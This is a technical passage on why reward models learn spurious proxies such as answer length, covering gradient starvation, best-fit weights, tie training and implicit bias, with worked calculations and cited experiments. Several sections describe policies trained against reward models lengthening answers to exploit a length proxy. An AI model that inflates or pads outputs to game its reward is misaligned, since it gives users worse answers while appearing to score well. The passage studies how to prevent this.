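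Later results showed a much smaller gain on CelebA. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training, which raised its worst-group accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 81.4% for spectral decoupling. Without group labels for tuning, the figures were 57.5% and 70.3%. They also tested the penalty on detecting toxic comments, where mentions of demographic groups were the proxy. With group labels for tuning, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to 69.9%. These figures are averages over only two runs, and the tuned baseline on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

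Puli and colleagues also dispute the explanation. They built a linear task in which one input always gives the correct label, a second input, the proxy, is ten times as large and matches the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on a test set where the proxy usually disagreed with the label. It had used the proxy for most training examples and the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions.

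Pezeshki and colleagues assume that features are nearly independent. That assumption fails in this task, yet spectral decoupling still works. Puli and colleagues trace the problem to logistic loss, which favours solutions whose smallest margin is large relative to the size of the weights. Using a large proxy and a little noise achieves this with smaller weights than using the correct input. When there are fewer inputs than examples, only the correct input can produce equal margins, so requiring the same margin on every example rules out the solution that uses the proxy.

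Equal margins work so well there because the correct input is free of noise. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse clusters of examples that vary around their averages. As the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear model approaches the solution for squared-error loss, in which a feature's weight has size

πμ / (v + πμ²)

when the cluster averages are at right angles. Here π is the cluster's share of the data, μ the size of its average and v the variance within clusters. With μ = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With v = 0.01 the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Variation within clusters thus lets the common proxy dominate even when the penalty controls the margins. Human preference data seem closer to this case, since quality is neither free of noise nor a perfect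 predictor of the label, and the best fit may itself use the proxy.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) included a related penalty among its baselines for reward models: batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which discourages extreme scores. A reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 72.23% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark with this penalty and 72.25% without it. RewardBench was not designed to isolate proxies, so these results are little evidence of whether spectral decoupling would reduce reliance on length.

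### A proxy that a policy can push

Spectral decoupling adds the harder feature without removing the easy one. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this by testing their Colored MNIST networks on images with colour but no digits. The ordinary and decoupled networks both scored 9.4%, which means both still relied on colour. The decoupled network made less confident predictions, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

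They consider this acceptable, and explain why with the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network may learn to follow the arrows instead of learning chess. They think the harm is in failing to learn chess, and that learning the arrows as well does no damage. That is reasonable for a classifier, because its predictions do not change the images it receives. But a policy trained against a reward model chooses the answers that the model scores, so it could add the spurious feature to them.

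A small calculation shows what a remaining weight on length would do. If the starting model's answers have normally distributed lengths with variance v, unrelated to quality, a weight of a on length makes the best policy under a KL penalty β lengthen the average answer by

a × v / β

Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and β is 0.1. A weight of 0.5 per hundred words makes the average answer 500 words longer. Cutting the weight to 0.1 reduces the increase to 100 words, but if a developer then lowers β to 0.02 to improve quality, the increase returns to 500 words. Only a weight of zero, or a reward that stops rising with length, removes the incentive.

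Training runs show the same kind of growth. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when a policy was trained against a fixed reward. When the reward was updated alongside the policy, it grew only from 553 to 648 tokens. The reward was learned by comparing the policy's answers with expert ones rather than from preference pairs, but the result shows that a policy can exploit length far more when the reward isn't corrected during training.

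Removing a direct reward for length may not stop answers from growing longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a system that scored answers against written criteria, with 90.2% of the weight on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, and the policy's answers grew longer even though the system used no preference-trained reward model.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

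In the linear theory, strength is the size of a singular value. It increases with how much a feature varies and with how many examples contain it. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine the two in a condition for very wide networks. A proxy dominates early training if

strength of proxy × (2q − 1) > strength of intended feature

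where q is the share of examples in which the proxy agrees with the label. In the worked example, the relevant strengths are the squared differences, 9 and 1, because they set how fast each feature adds to the margin. If the longer answer is preferred in a share q of the pairs and quality always favours the preferred answer, length dominates at first whenever q exceeds 5/9, or 55.6%. The longer answer won more often than that in all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. The strengths of 9 and 1 are invented, but they show that a strong proxy needs only a slight majority.

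A feature's strength depends on the network as well as the data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it), and shows that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. Lim and colleagues measured availability by how closely a set of labels aligns with the directions that a network learns fastest. In two image datasets, the proxy labels were less predictive than the true labels but more available to a pretrained network.

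Hermann and colleagues prove that a bias towards available features is inevitable in a network with one layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) but not in a linear network. Lim and colleagues find such a bias in linear networks too, and they attribute the difference to the earlier analysis, which they say assumed very little variation within each cluster. Their weight formula supports this explanation, since the size of a cluster hardly matters when v is close to zero.

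A feature may also be easy to learn because it is simple, meaning that a straight boundary separates the classes, while a complex feature needs a curved or broken one. Morwani and colleagues prove that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only one input if that input alone separates the classes with a straight boundary. This holds even if any number of other inputs could separate the classes with more complex boundaries. The proof requires the inputs to be independent within each class and training to converge.

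Shah and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten 0s to photographs of cars and handwritten 1s to photographs of trucks. Either half was enough to classify the image, but the trained networks' predictions depended only on the digit. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined this task and found that networks do learn something about the photographs, visible in the strongest components of their weights, even though their predictions don't depend on it.

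Reward models have a linear scoring layer, so it matters whether retraining only that layer can recover such a feature. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network on data that paired each digit with two of four kinds of photograph, then tested it with the pairing broken. Accuracy was 49.24%. Retraining the last layer on data without the pairing raised it to 68.12%, while a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%. The first network had kept part of the information and apparently lost the rest in earlier layers.

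Training can also strengthen the features a network already uses. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that each layer increases the weight of inputs in proportion to their influence on the output. One of the paper's networks detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22. The linearised theory leaves out this reinforcement because it holds the network's features fixed.

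Networks may appear to favour simple features partly because those features are common. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training dynamics, summarises evidence that networks learn differences between averages before correlations and more complex patterns, and that language models learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs early. It also raises the possibility that networks favour common patterns, which tend to be simple, rather than simplicity itself. The difference matters in practice because developers can more easily change how often a proxy occurs in the preference pairs than how complex it is.

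A feature's simplicity and strength do not permanently determine whether a network relies on it, because the network's preference can change with more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the information needed to describe a rule and the information needed to describe the examples it fails to predict. With more data, a complex rule that predicts better can reduce the total, and the networks in the paper switched features as this account predicts. If the simple proxy predicts every label, however, a more complex rule takes more information to describe without improving the predictions.

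### When starvation helps

Starvation affects weak features whether or not they are useful. If the differences in the worked example were 1 for length and 3 for quality, quality would supply 4.5 of the margin of 5 and starve length. The reward model would then rank the reversed pair correctly, with a margin of 4. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation protects networks from overfitting in this way when the strongest features remain valid on new data, since many weak features reflect chance patterns in the training sample.

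Making a network learn all its features at the same speed could do harm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies this by comparing optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest components of the data first. An idealised version of the Muon optimiser learns all components at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weak ones first. This removes the head start of strong features, but the paper cites earlier evidence that faster learning can also increase reliance on spurious features. The choice of optimiser can change the order of learning even when the starting weights and data are the same.

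Which features a reward model learns depends on how strong they are. A refusal and a harmful answer differ in almost every sentence, so the distinction that matters is easy to learn. But a correct program and one with a single wrong line are nearly identical, so any difference in length or layout may be easier to detect than the error.

### Evidence from language models and reward models

Most of the evidence so far comes from images or synthetic data, and it rarely includes measurements of the gradients. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the definition of starvation concerns the trained network, and that the original paper does not show gradients shrinking during training.

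Zhao and Du (2026) tracked gradients in a small language model trained on synthetic computer code in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. Gradients for variable names stayed low early in training, although the model was still making large errors, and then rose sharply. They attribute the low gradients to attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier tokens. When nearly all the attention goes to punctuation and keywords, the gradient reaching the token that matters falls exponentially with the gap between its attention score and theirs. Zhao and Du call this gradient starvation, but it was temporary, and it differs from the effect in the worked example, where the gradient disappears because the loss is already low.

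*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) used DPO to teach a Llama 2 model to accept or reject statements expressing various attitudes, with 1,000 statements per attitude. The loss fell faster for attitudes whose two groups of statements were further apart in the model's hidden states. When two attitudes were trained together, the one that aligned better with the combined gradient was again learned faster. This confirms that preference training favours distinctions the model already separates well. But each attitude had its own examples, so the experiment does not show gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the error signal needed to learn another from the same pair.

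Xie and colleagues provide the most direct result for reward models. They show that the size of the gradient on the scoring layer for one preference pair is exactly

(1 − σ(margin)) × distance between the hidden states of the two answers

If the network beneath is sufficiently smooth, its gradient is at most a constant times the same product. Among pairs with nearly equal error signals, the measured gradient still increased with distance. In RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. A reward model may therefore learn little from a pair it ranks wrongly because the network represents the two answers similarly.

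Their correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the pair's two answers and multiplies the result by a running average of these distances. They tested it with two base models and two preference datasets.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning accuracy, standard loss | Reasoning accuracy, NormBT | Average accuracy, standard loss | Average accuracy, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
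| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.41% | 80.71% | 72.25% | 73.57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.70% | 76.93% | 75.24% | 76.96% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.46% | 80.71% | 78.63% | 80.12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.05% | 74.60% | 80.31% | 81.48% |

NormBT's gains are largest where the theory predicts them, and in best-of-n sampling it also selected answers that a larger reward model scored higher. But the results depend heavily on the details of the correction. Without the running average, Gemma's average accuracy on the first dataset fell to 67.78%, well below its accuracy with the standard loss.

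NormBT rescales whole pairs, not individual features, so in the worked example it would shrink the contributions of length and quality equally and leave their ratio at 3 to 1. NormBT can help if the data also contain pairs that differ only in quality. Suppose one pair has differences in length and quality of (3, 1) and another has (0, 1). At the first step, the standard loss pushes length and quality in the ratio 3 to 2. Dividing each pair by its distance changes this to 0.95 to 1.32, so quality grows faster. The result of Xie and colleagues therefore explains how a strong feature gets ahead, but does not measure how much that feature then starves a weaker one.

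Another result is consistent with gradient starvation but does not establish it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) applies DPO to pairs in which one fixed model always wrote the preferred answer and another always wrote the rejected one. The training margin rose without a matching improvement in the policy, and the paper suggests that the policy may have learned to recognise traces of the two models. Such traces would be present in every pair and could have made the loss small before the policy learned much about quality. But they could also have raised the margin without preventing the policy from learning other features.

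No published study appears to have measured gradient starvation directly in a language reward model. Doing so would require training the same model twice, on two sets of pairs that differ only in the strength of a proxy, and comparing how strongly the resulting models respond to quality. Tracking the gradient along the quality direction during both runs would show whether that gradient shrank because the proxy had already lowered the loss.

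Balancing the length of preferred and rejected answers is a rough version of this experiment. If length had been starving other features, the model should learn them better from balanced data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing weakened the link between score and length but also lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences. This is only weak evidence against starvation, because the labels favour longer answers, so a model that stops using length will agree with them less often even if it judges quality better.

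## Why more preference data does not remove a proxy, and what tied pairs change

In gradient starvation, a reward model relies on a proxy because of the order in which it learns features. A model can also rely on a proxy because the weights that best fit the preference data use it. In that case, longer training brings the model closer to those weights, and more pairs from the same source only help estimate those weights more precisely.

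### When the best fit includes a proxy

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues analyse this problem for linear models trained with DPO. A linear reward model trained from zero weights is the special case with β = 1. They assume that people's choices depend only on the intended features, that training changes the weights on a fixed set of features, and that no feature is an exact combination of the others. They also assume margins well below 1, where σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. This approximation's error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. The labels can all be correct and need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

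Let c be the difference in an intended feature between the preferred and the rejected answer, s the difference in a proxy, and E[·] the average over every pair the source could produce. The average gradient is zero when

E[c²] w(c) + E[cs] w(s) = 2 E[c]

E[cs] w(c) + E[s²] w(s) = 2 E[s]

where w(c) and w(s) are the two weights. Solving for the proxy's weight gives

w(s) = 2 ( E[c²] E[s] − E[cs] E[c] ) / ( E[c²] E[s²] − E[cs]² )

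This formula does not include the number of pairs. The E[s] term is the mean bias, which arises when preferred answers have more of the proxy on average. The E[cs] term is correlation leakage, which arises when the proxy and the intended feature vary together. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that if E[s] or E[cs] is not zero, the best fit gives the proxy some weight unless the two terms happen to cancel.

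Cancellation is more common than this wording suggests. Suppose a reward model compares two answers using only a quality signal and length. Each is +1 if it favours the answer people preferred and −1 if it favours the other. The quality signal favours the preferred answer in 75% of pairs. With unlimited data, the exact minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss depends on how length relates to the quality signal and to people's preferences.

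| Role of length | Length favours preferred answer | Length agrees with quality signal | Best weight on quality signal | Best weight on length | Length weight from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence about the choice | 60% | 55% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Only accompanies the quality signal | 60% | 70% | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Accompanies the quality signal, data balanced for length | 50% | 70% | 1.57 | −0.83 | −0.48 |

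The longer answer wins 60% of the time in each of the top two rows, but length gets weight only in the top row. In the middle row, length does not help predict the choice once the quality signal is known. The same holds for any proxy if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model measures every intended feature exactly. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues simulated labels of this kind with correlated features. The total weight on the proxies rose above its predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. The best fit to unlimited data of this kind gives the proxies no weight, so the excess comes from unfinished training or the finite sample.

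The top row is probably closer to real reward models. A network measures quality imperfectly, so length can carry information about quality that the network cannot otherwise detect.

The bottom row shows that balancing the data can make the best fit penalise length, even though longer and shorter answers win equally often. This happens because people choose the answer favoured by the quality signal 92% of the time when it is shorter, but only 68% of the time when it is longer. This effect may help explain why Singhal and colleagues found slightly negative correlations between score and length on two datasets after balancing them.

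### More pairs from the same source

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues split the loss of performance on new data into estimation error and shift error. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so 64 times as much data makes it about eight times smaller. Shift error comes from the difference between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new data, so adding training pairs does not change it.

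When only the proxy's average changes, the expected log-probability of the correct choice changes by about

w(s) × (new average of s − training average of s) / 2

If the average stays the same, this change is zero, and the proxy's weight may do no harm. However, training a policy against the reward model systematically changes the average. In the top row of the table, quality always outweighs a length difference of 1. But if the score remains linear, a policy that makes a worse answer 3 units longer gains 1.22 points for length and loses only 1.10 for quality.

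To test the prediction outside linear models, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues trained a small neural network as a reward model on artificial data. A hidden quality variable determined the preferences, and both the intended features and the proxies tracked it. A fixed random network mixed the features and proxies so that the reward model could not read any of them directly. On test pairs where the proxies' correlation with quality was reversed, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

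This confirms that more data of the same kind may not help, but the design makes the reward model unusually likely to rely on the proxies. One proxy measured quality more accurately than the intended features, with a noise level of 0.15 compared with their 1.0. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much weight a reward model trained on human preference data would give a proxy.

Data from different sources can help where more data from the same sources does not, because it changes the averages in the formula. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues on theoretical grounds that spurious features are more likely when a few language models write all the answers than when many do. Its experiments compared training data from a single pair of models with data from a mixture, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. Accuracy on the training preferences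 differed by about 27%, which the paper attributes to traces of the individual models in the single-pair data.

### One minimum for every starting point

If the features are fixed and none is a linear combination of the others, the Bradley-Terry loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. If two different sets of weights both had the lowest possible loss, the weights halfway between them would have a lower loss still, which is impossible. The loss can therefore have only one minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches it from any starting point.

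In the top row of the table, the model ends with weights of 1.10 on quality and 0.41 on length, whether it starts with both at zero or with 5 on quality and zero on length. Training a hundred scoring layers from different seeds on the same frozen network would produce the same reward model each time, so averaging them would change nothing.

The loss has a minimum only if no weights rank all the pairs correctly. Otherwise it keeps falling as the weights grow, but gradient descent still converges to a single ratio between the weights, whatever their starting values.

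Feature strength doesn't affect the minimum either. Measuring length in thousands of words rather than hundreds makes the best weight ten times larger but leaves every score unchanged.

Short training is one way in which real reward models escape the argument. While margins are small, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by

1 − learning rate × λ / 4

where λ is the average squared difference in the feature, assuming that it varies independently of the others. With a learning rate of 0.005 and λ = 1, 29% of the initial distance remains after 1,000 steps and almost none after 15,000. With λ = 0.01, 83% remains even after 15,000 steps. Starting weights can therefore persist on features that hardly vary in the preference pairs. If a policy later varies such a feature a great deal, those starting weights will affect which answers score highest.

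The argument does not apply to deep networks, because training changes the features as well as the weights on them. This makes the loss non-convex, so different starting points can lead to different minima. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues' theorems do not cover this case. Their neural network experiment shows that reliance on proxies can persist, but not that every initialisation would produce the same reliance.

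Starting from a different pretrained network can also help when training changes only the scoring layer, because the new network supplies different features and the loss therefore has a different minimum. Suppose a better network raises the accuracy of the quality signal in the top row from 75% to 95%, while length still provides separate evidence. The best weight on quality rises from 1.10 to 2.94, and the weight on length stays at 0.41. A policy would then need more than 7 units of extra length, instead of just under 3, to outweigh the quality signal. The gain comes from representing quality better, which a new seed for the scoring layer cannot do.

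### How a tie shrinks the proxy's weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose changing the data by adding ties. They give each tie a random label and train on it with the ordinary loss. On average, this is equivalent to including the tie once with each answer marked as preferred and halving the loss. If m is the margin in one direction, the two losses add up to

log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)

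The derivative with respect to m is

σ(m) − (1 − σ(m)) = tanh(m/2)

When a pair is tied and its label is random, training pushes the two scores together, because the logistic loss corrects a confident prediction that disagrees with the label much more strongly than it reinforces one that agrees. If the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, a label favouring that answer pushes the margin up with strength 0.12, while the opposite label pushes it down with strength 0.88. The two effects balance on average only when the margin is zero.

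If the answers differ by d in length but not in quality, the margin is w(s) × d. The gradient is zero on the quality weight and d × tanh(w(s)d/2) on the length weight, so it always pushes the length weight towards zero.

Suppose ties make up 30% of the training set, and the other pairs follow the top row of the table. If the tied answers differ by 2 units of length, the best weight on length falls from 0.41 to 0.12, while the weight on quality barely changes (1.10 to 1.09). If they differ by 1 unit, the weight on length falls only to 0.26. Ties therefore lower the weight on a proxy more when the tied answers differ more on that proxy.

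The weight does not reach zero, because the push from the ties weakens as the weight shrinks, while the other pairs continue to reward length. For proxies that vary equally and independently, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues bound the remaining share of the weight by

αλ / ( αλ + (1 − α)σ² )

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ is the proxies' average squared difference in those pairs, and σ² is the same quantity in tied pairs. With 30% ties and σ² five times λ, the proxies keep at most 32% of their original weight. The linear simulations followed this formula closely.

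The bound also requires a stability condition, which rules out ties that increase the model's overall reliance on the proxies. Ties can violate this condition when proxies are correlated with one another. For example, training on tied pairs that differ only in length may reduce the model's weight on length but increase its weight on lists, which often appear in longer responses.

In the neural network experiment, making 25% of the training pairs ties raised accuracy on the reversed pairs from about 25% to about 70%. A blog post on the research, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports that this took a training set of 32,000 pairs. With little data, estimation error was still the larger problem, and ties made little visible difference.

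### The hotel experiment

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also tested ties on a language model. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and certain amenities determined the correct choice. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, did not affect the correct choice but correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs.

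Each informative tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. One, chosen at random, was given the highest values of the seven irrelevant details, and the other was given the lowest. In the uninformative ties, these details still followed the small remaining difference in quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. Ties made up 30% of the enlarged training set.

| Training data | Accuracy, same correlation as in training | Accuracy, correlation removed | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
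|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation was reversed, without lowering accuracy on familiar data. In a separate set of runs with five seeds, accuracy on reversed pairs rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the data, about half the 22.3-point gain when they made up 50%. The standard deviation across seeds also fell, from 2.9 to 0.9 points, so the outcome depended less on the random choices in training.

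The models trained with ties saw more data than the model trained on ordinary pairs alone, which could explain their gain. The blog post argues against this because the neural network's accuracy stayed flat as ordinary data increased, and because informative ties helped more than uninformative ones. The second comparison is better evidence because the amount of data is the same, but it accounts for only 9.8 points of the 22.5-point gain. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs to the hotel data, instead of ties, would directly test whether extra data explains the remainder.

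The model probably still used the irrelevant details to some extent. If the three tests were equally difficult, a model that ignored those details would score about the same on all of them, but this model's accuracy was almost 10 points lower with the correlation removed than on familiar data. The task is also much tidier than human preference data, because the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and could change them at will.

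### What ties require of the labeller

Ties work only if someone can recognise that two answers are equally good despite a difference in the proxy. Suppose labellers value one unit of length as much as 0.3 units of quality. When they call two answers equal, the longer one is actually worse by 0.3 units of quality for each extra unit of length. The margin on such a tie is

( w(s) − 0.3 w(c) ) × difference in length

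Training on the ties pushes this towards zero, so the reward model learns the labellers' bias and gives length 0.3 times the weight it gives quality.

Tie training is therefore better suited to proxies that the reward model favours more than people do. Jargon may be one of these. Lists are harder to correct this way, because people liked them even in the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Labellers might rate a well-formatted answer equal to a slightly better plain one, and training on such ties would preserve the preference for lists.

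A commenter on the blog post raised a similar objection about answers that only look good to a fallible judge. The commenter supposed that quick judgement correlates at 0.8 with real quality and careful judgement at 0.95, and that the errors of the two are strongly related. Ties chosen by careful judgement could then reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance. The person who replied accepted this description and agreed that ties cannot make the model more accurate than careful judgement.

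Small errors in the ties matter less if they have no consistent direction. In linear simulations, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues used near-ties in which the intended features had a variance of 0.1 and the proxies had a variance of 5. The weight on the proxies still fell sharply, and the weights on the intended features moved closer to those learned without proxies.

Developers who know the proxy can make a tied pair by rewriting an answer to change only that feature. If they only suspect several proxies, they can vary length, style and formatting while preserving the content. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also suggest combining answers across prompts to vary many features at once, including ones nobody has identified. They leave open how to construct reliable ties automatically and at scale.

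### Choosing which ties to use

When a model already scores the two responses in a tied pair equally, the margin is zero and the pair contributes no gradient. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues use this to reduce the number of ties needed. They train a model on ordinary pairs, measure its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then retrain from the original starting weights on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

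Moya, Matlia and colleagues also derive a more precise measure, the tie's influence, which estimates how much adding the tie would reduce the proxies' contribution to the margins. It accounts for how the other weights readjust. If the influence is negative, the tie increases reliance on proxies. In linear models, the predicted influence had the correct sign for 99.8% of ties. Calculating it for a language model takes a lot of computation, whereas the margin requires only scoring the answers. They prove that selecting ties by margin gives the largest expected reduction of any method that uses margins alone. The proof assumes a linear model, a small addition of ties, and proxy differences that follow a particular normal distribution.

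The experiments compared selected ties with ties drawn at random from the same pool. One task was a new version of the hotel choice. In the other, the preferred answer was always the safer of the two. It usually contained more copies of one emoji than the rejected answer during training, but fewer in the test. Both tasks used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Task, correlation reversed | Accuracy, 500 random ties | Accuracy, 500 ties selected by margin | Selected ties needed to beat 750 random ties |
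|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

In a small neural reward model, training on 500 selected ties raised accuracy by about 7.5 points over random selection and did better than training on 1,500 random ties. On the hotel task, selecting ties by margin worked about as well as selecting them by estimated influence, and on the emoji task it worked better. The advantage over random selection narrowed as the selection approached the full pool, where every method uses the same ties.

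These pools contained few false ties because the researchers made each tie by changing only the known proxies in a preferred answer. If people labelled the ties instead, they would mark some pairs as tied when one answer is better. A good reward model may correctly have a large margin on those pairs, so selecting by margin would favour them. Training on them as ties would then teach the model to ignore real differences in quality. Checking the selected pairs again could reduce this risk.

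### Other ways to change the pairs

Earlier work also used ties in preference training. *TODO* (2024) extended the preference model to represent a tie as a third outcome, whereas tie training keeps the ordinary loss. RRM (Liu et al., 2025) trains reward models on neutral pairs with soft labels. If the label gives each answer a probability of one half, the loss equals the average loss with random labels, and RRM and tie training then differ mainly in how they construct the pairs.

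Counterfactual pairs change one feature of an answer and keep the rest fixed. Moya, Matlia and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who use them against length bias. A developer can also select or write pairs in which the better answer has less of the proxy. The blog post acknowledges that such pairs reduce the proxy's weight more per example than ties do, because every label counts against the proxy. However, someone has to identify the proxy first, and too many of these pairs can give it a negative weight. Ties stop reducing the weight once it reaches zero, and they can reduce the weight on a proxy nobody has identified if the tied answers happen to differ in it.

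Reweighting changes how much each existing pair counts and needs no new answers. In the top row of the first table, counting each pair 2.25 times when the quality signal favours the preferred answer and length favours the other would reduce the best weight on length to zero. Patterning, a method by Wang and colleagues (2026), chooses the pair weights using susceptibilities, which estimate how the reward model's behaviour would respond to small changes in the data. Dynamic reweighting updates the weights during training as the model changes. Both approaches need pairs in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree, because increasing the weight of an empty group has no effect.

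## How the starting weights affect which feature is learned

When the proxy and the intended feature never favour opposite responses in a training pair, the starting weights help determine which of the two a reward model uses. A feature has an advantage if it starts with a larger weight, or if the starting weights represent it more strongly, which makes its weight grow faster throughout training. In a linear model, only the advantage from stronger representation lasts if training goes on long enough.

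### A head start and a stronger representation

In the worked example of gradient starvation, the preferred answer in every pair is 3 units longer and 1 unit better, and both weights start at zero. When the margin on these pairs reaches 5, the model gives a margin of −4 to the reversed pair, in which the better answer is 3 units shorter.

Suppose quality starts with a weight of 2.5 instead. The margin is then 2.5 before training begins, and gradient descent again adds to the weights on length and quality in the ratio 3 to 1. When the margin reaches 5, the length weight has grown by 0.75 and the quality weight by 0.25, to 2.75. The margin on the reversed pair is then −3 × 0.75 + 2.75 = 0.5, so the model ranks it correctly. The two answers in the reversed pair tie when the training margin reaches 5.625, and beyond that the model scores the longer, worse answer higher.

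A developer would have trouble noticing the change. With very small steps, reaching a margin of 5.625 takes less than twice as long as reaching 5. Between those margins, the training loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.0036, and the model would only appear to grow more confident on held-out pairs from the same source.

A different pretrained network might represent the same answers with a difference of 1 in length and 3 in quality. The reward model then keeps ranking them correctly, and the margin grows with further training. Even if the starting weights favour length, the harm is only temporary.

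| Differences in length and quality | Starting weights | Reversed pair at training margin 5 | At 5.625 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | Both zero | −4 | −4.5 | −8 |
| 3 and 1 | Quality 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 1 and 3 | Both zero | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | Length 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

In the second row, training never erases the head start. The starting weights (0, 2.5) are the sum of (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.75, 2.25). The second part adds nothing to the training margin, because 3 × (−0.75) + 2.25 = 0, so no gradient changes it. It adds a constant 4.5 to the margin of the reversed pair. Each point of training margin subtracts 0.8 from the reversed pair's margin, which reaches zero when the training margin is 5.625. Beyond that point, the pair is ranked wrongly. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would remove the constant part and make the wrong ranking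 appear sooner.

Developers normally attach a new scoring layer with random weights, so a head start of this size is unlikely to arise by chance. It could arise if they first trained the model on pairs that isolate quality, or started from an older reward model.

### Where long training leads

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this result. It applies to linear models when some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly. With logistic loss and small enough steps, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

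w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a weight vector of a given length. The starting weights affect only the remainder, which the growing first term eventually outweighs.

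This happens because the error signal falls exponentially as a pair's margin grows. Late in training, nearly all the gradient, and so nearly all the new weight, comes from the pairs with the smallest margins. If every pair has differences (3, 1) in length and quality, ŵ is (0.3, 0.1), and length ends with three times the weight of quality whatever the starting weights. In the other representation, ŵ is (0.1, 0.3).

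When the model can rank all pairs correctly, gradient descent favours short weight vectors, and a strong feature needs less weight to produce the same margin. Feature strength therefore affects the final scores in this case, but not when labels conflict.

Data can still override both influences. Suppose a developer adds a single pair in which the better answer is 1 unit better and 1 unit shorter. The shortest vector that gives both kinds of pair a margin of 1 is then (0, 1), which gives length no weight. This holds however many pairs of the first kind there are.

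In practice, training would stop long before reaching that limit. Soudry and colleagues show that after t training steps the loss shrinks like 1/t, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only like 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, says that late training mostly lengthens the weight vector and slowly rotates it. In the example where the quality weight starts at 2.5, the length weight is 0.27 times the quality weight at a margin of 5. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 160 times as long as reaching 5, and the ratio is then 0.69, still far from its final value of 3.

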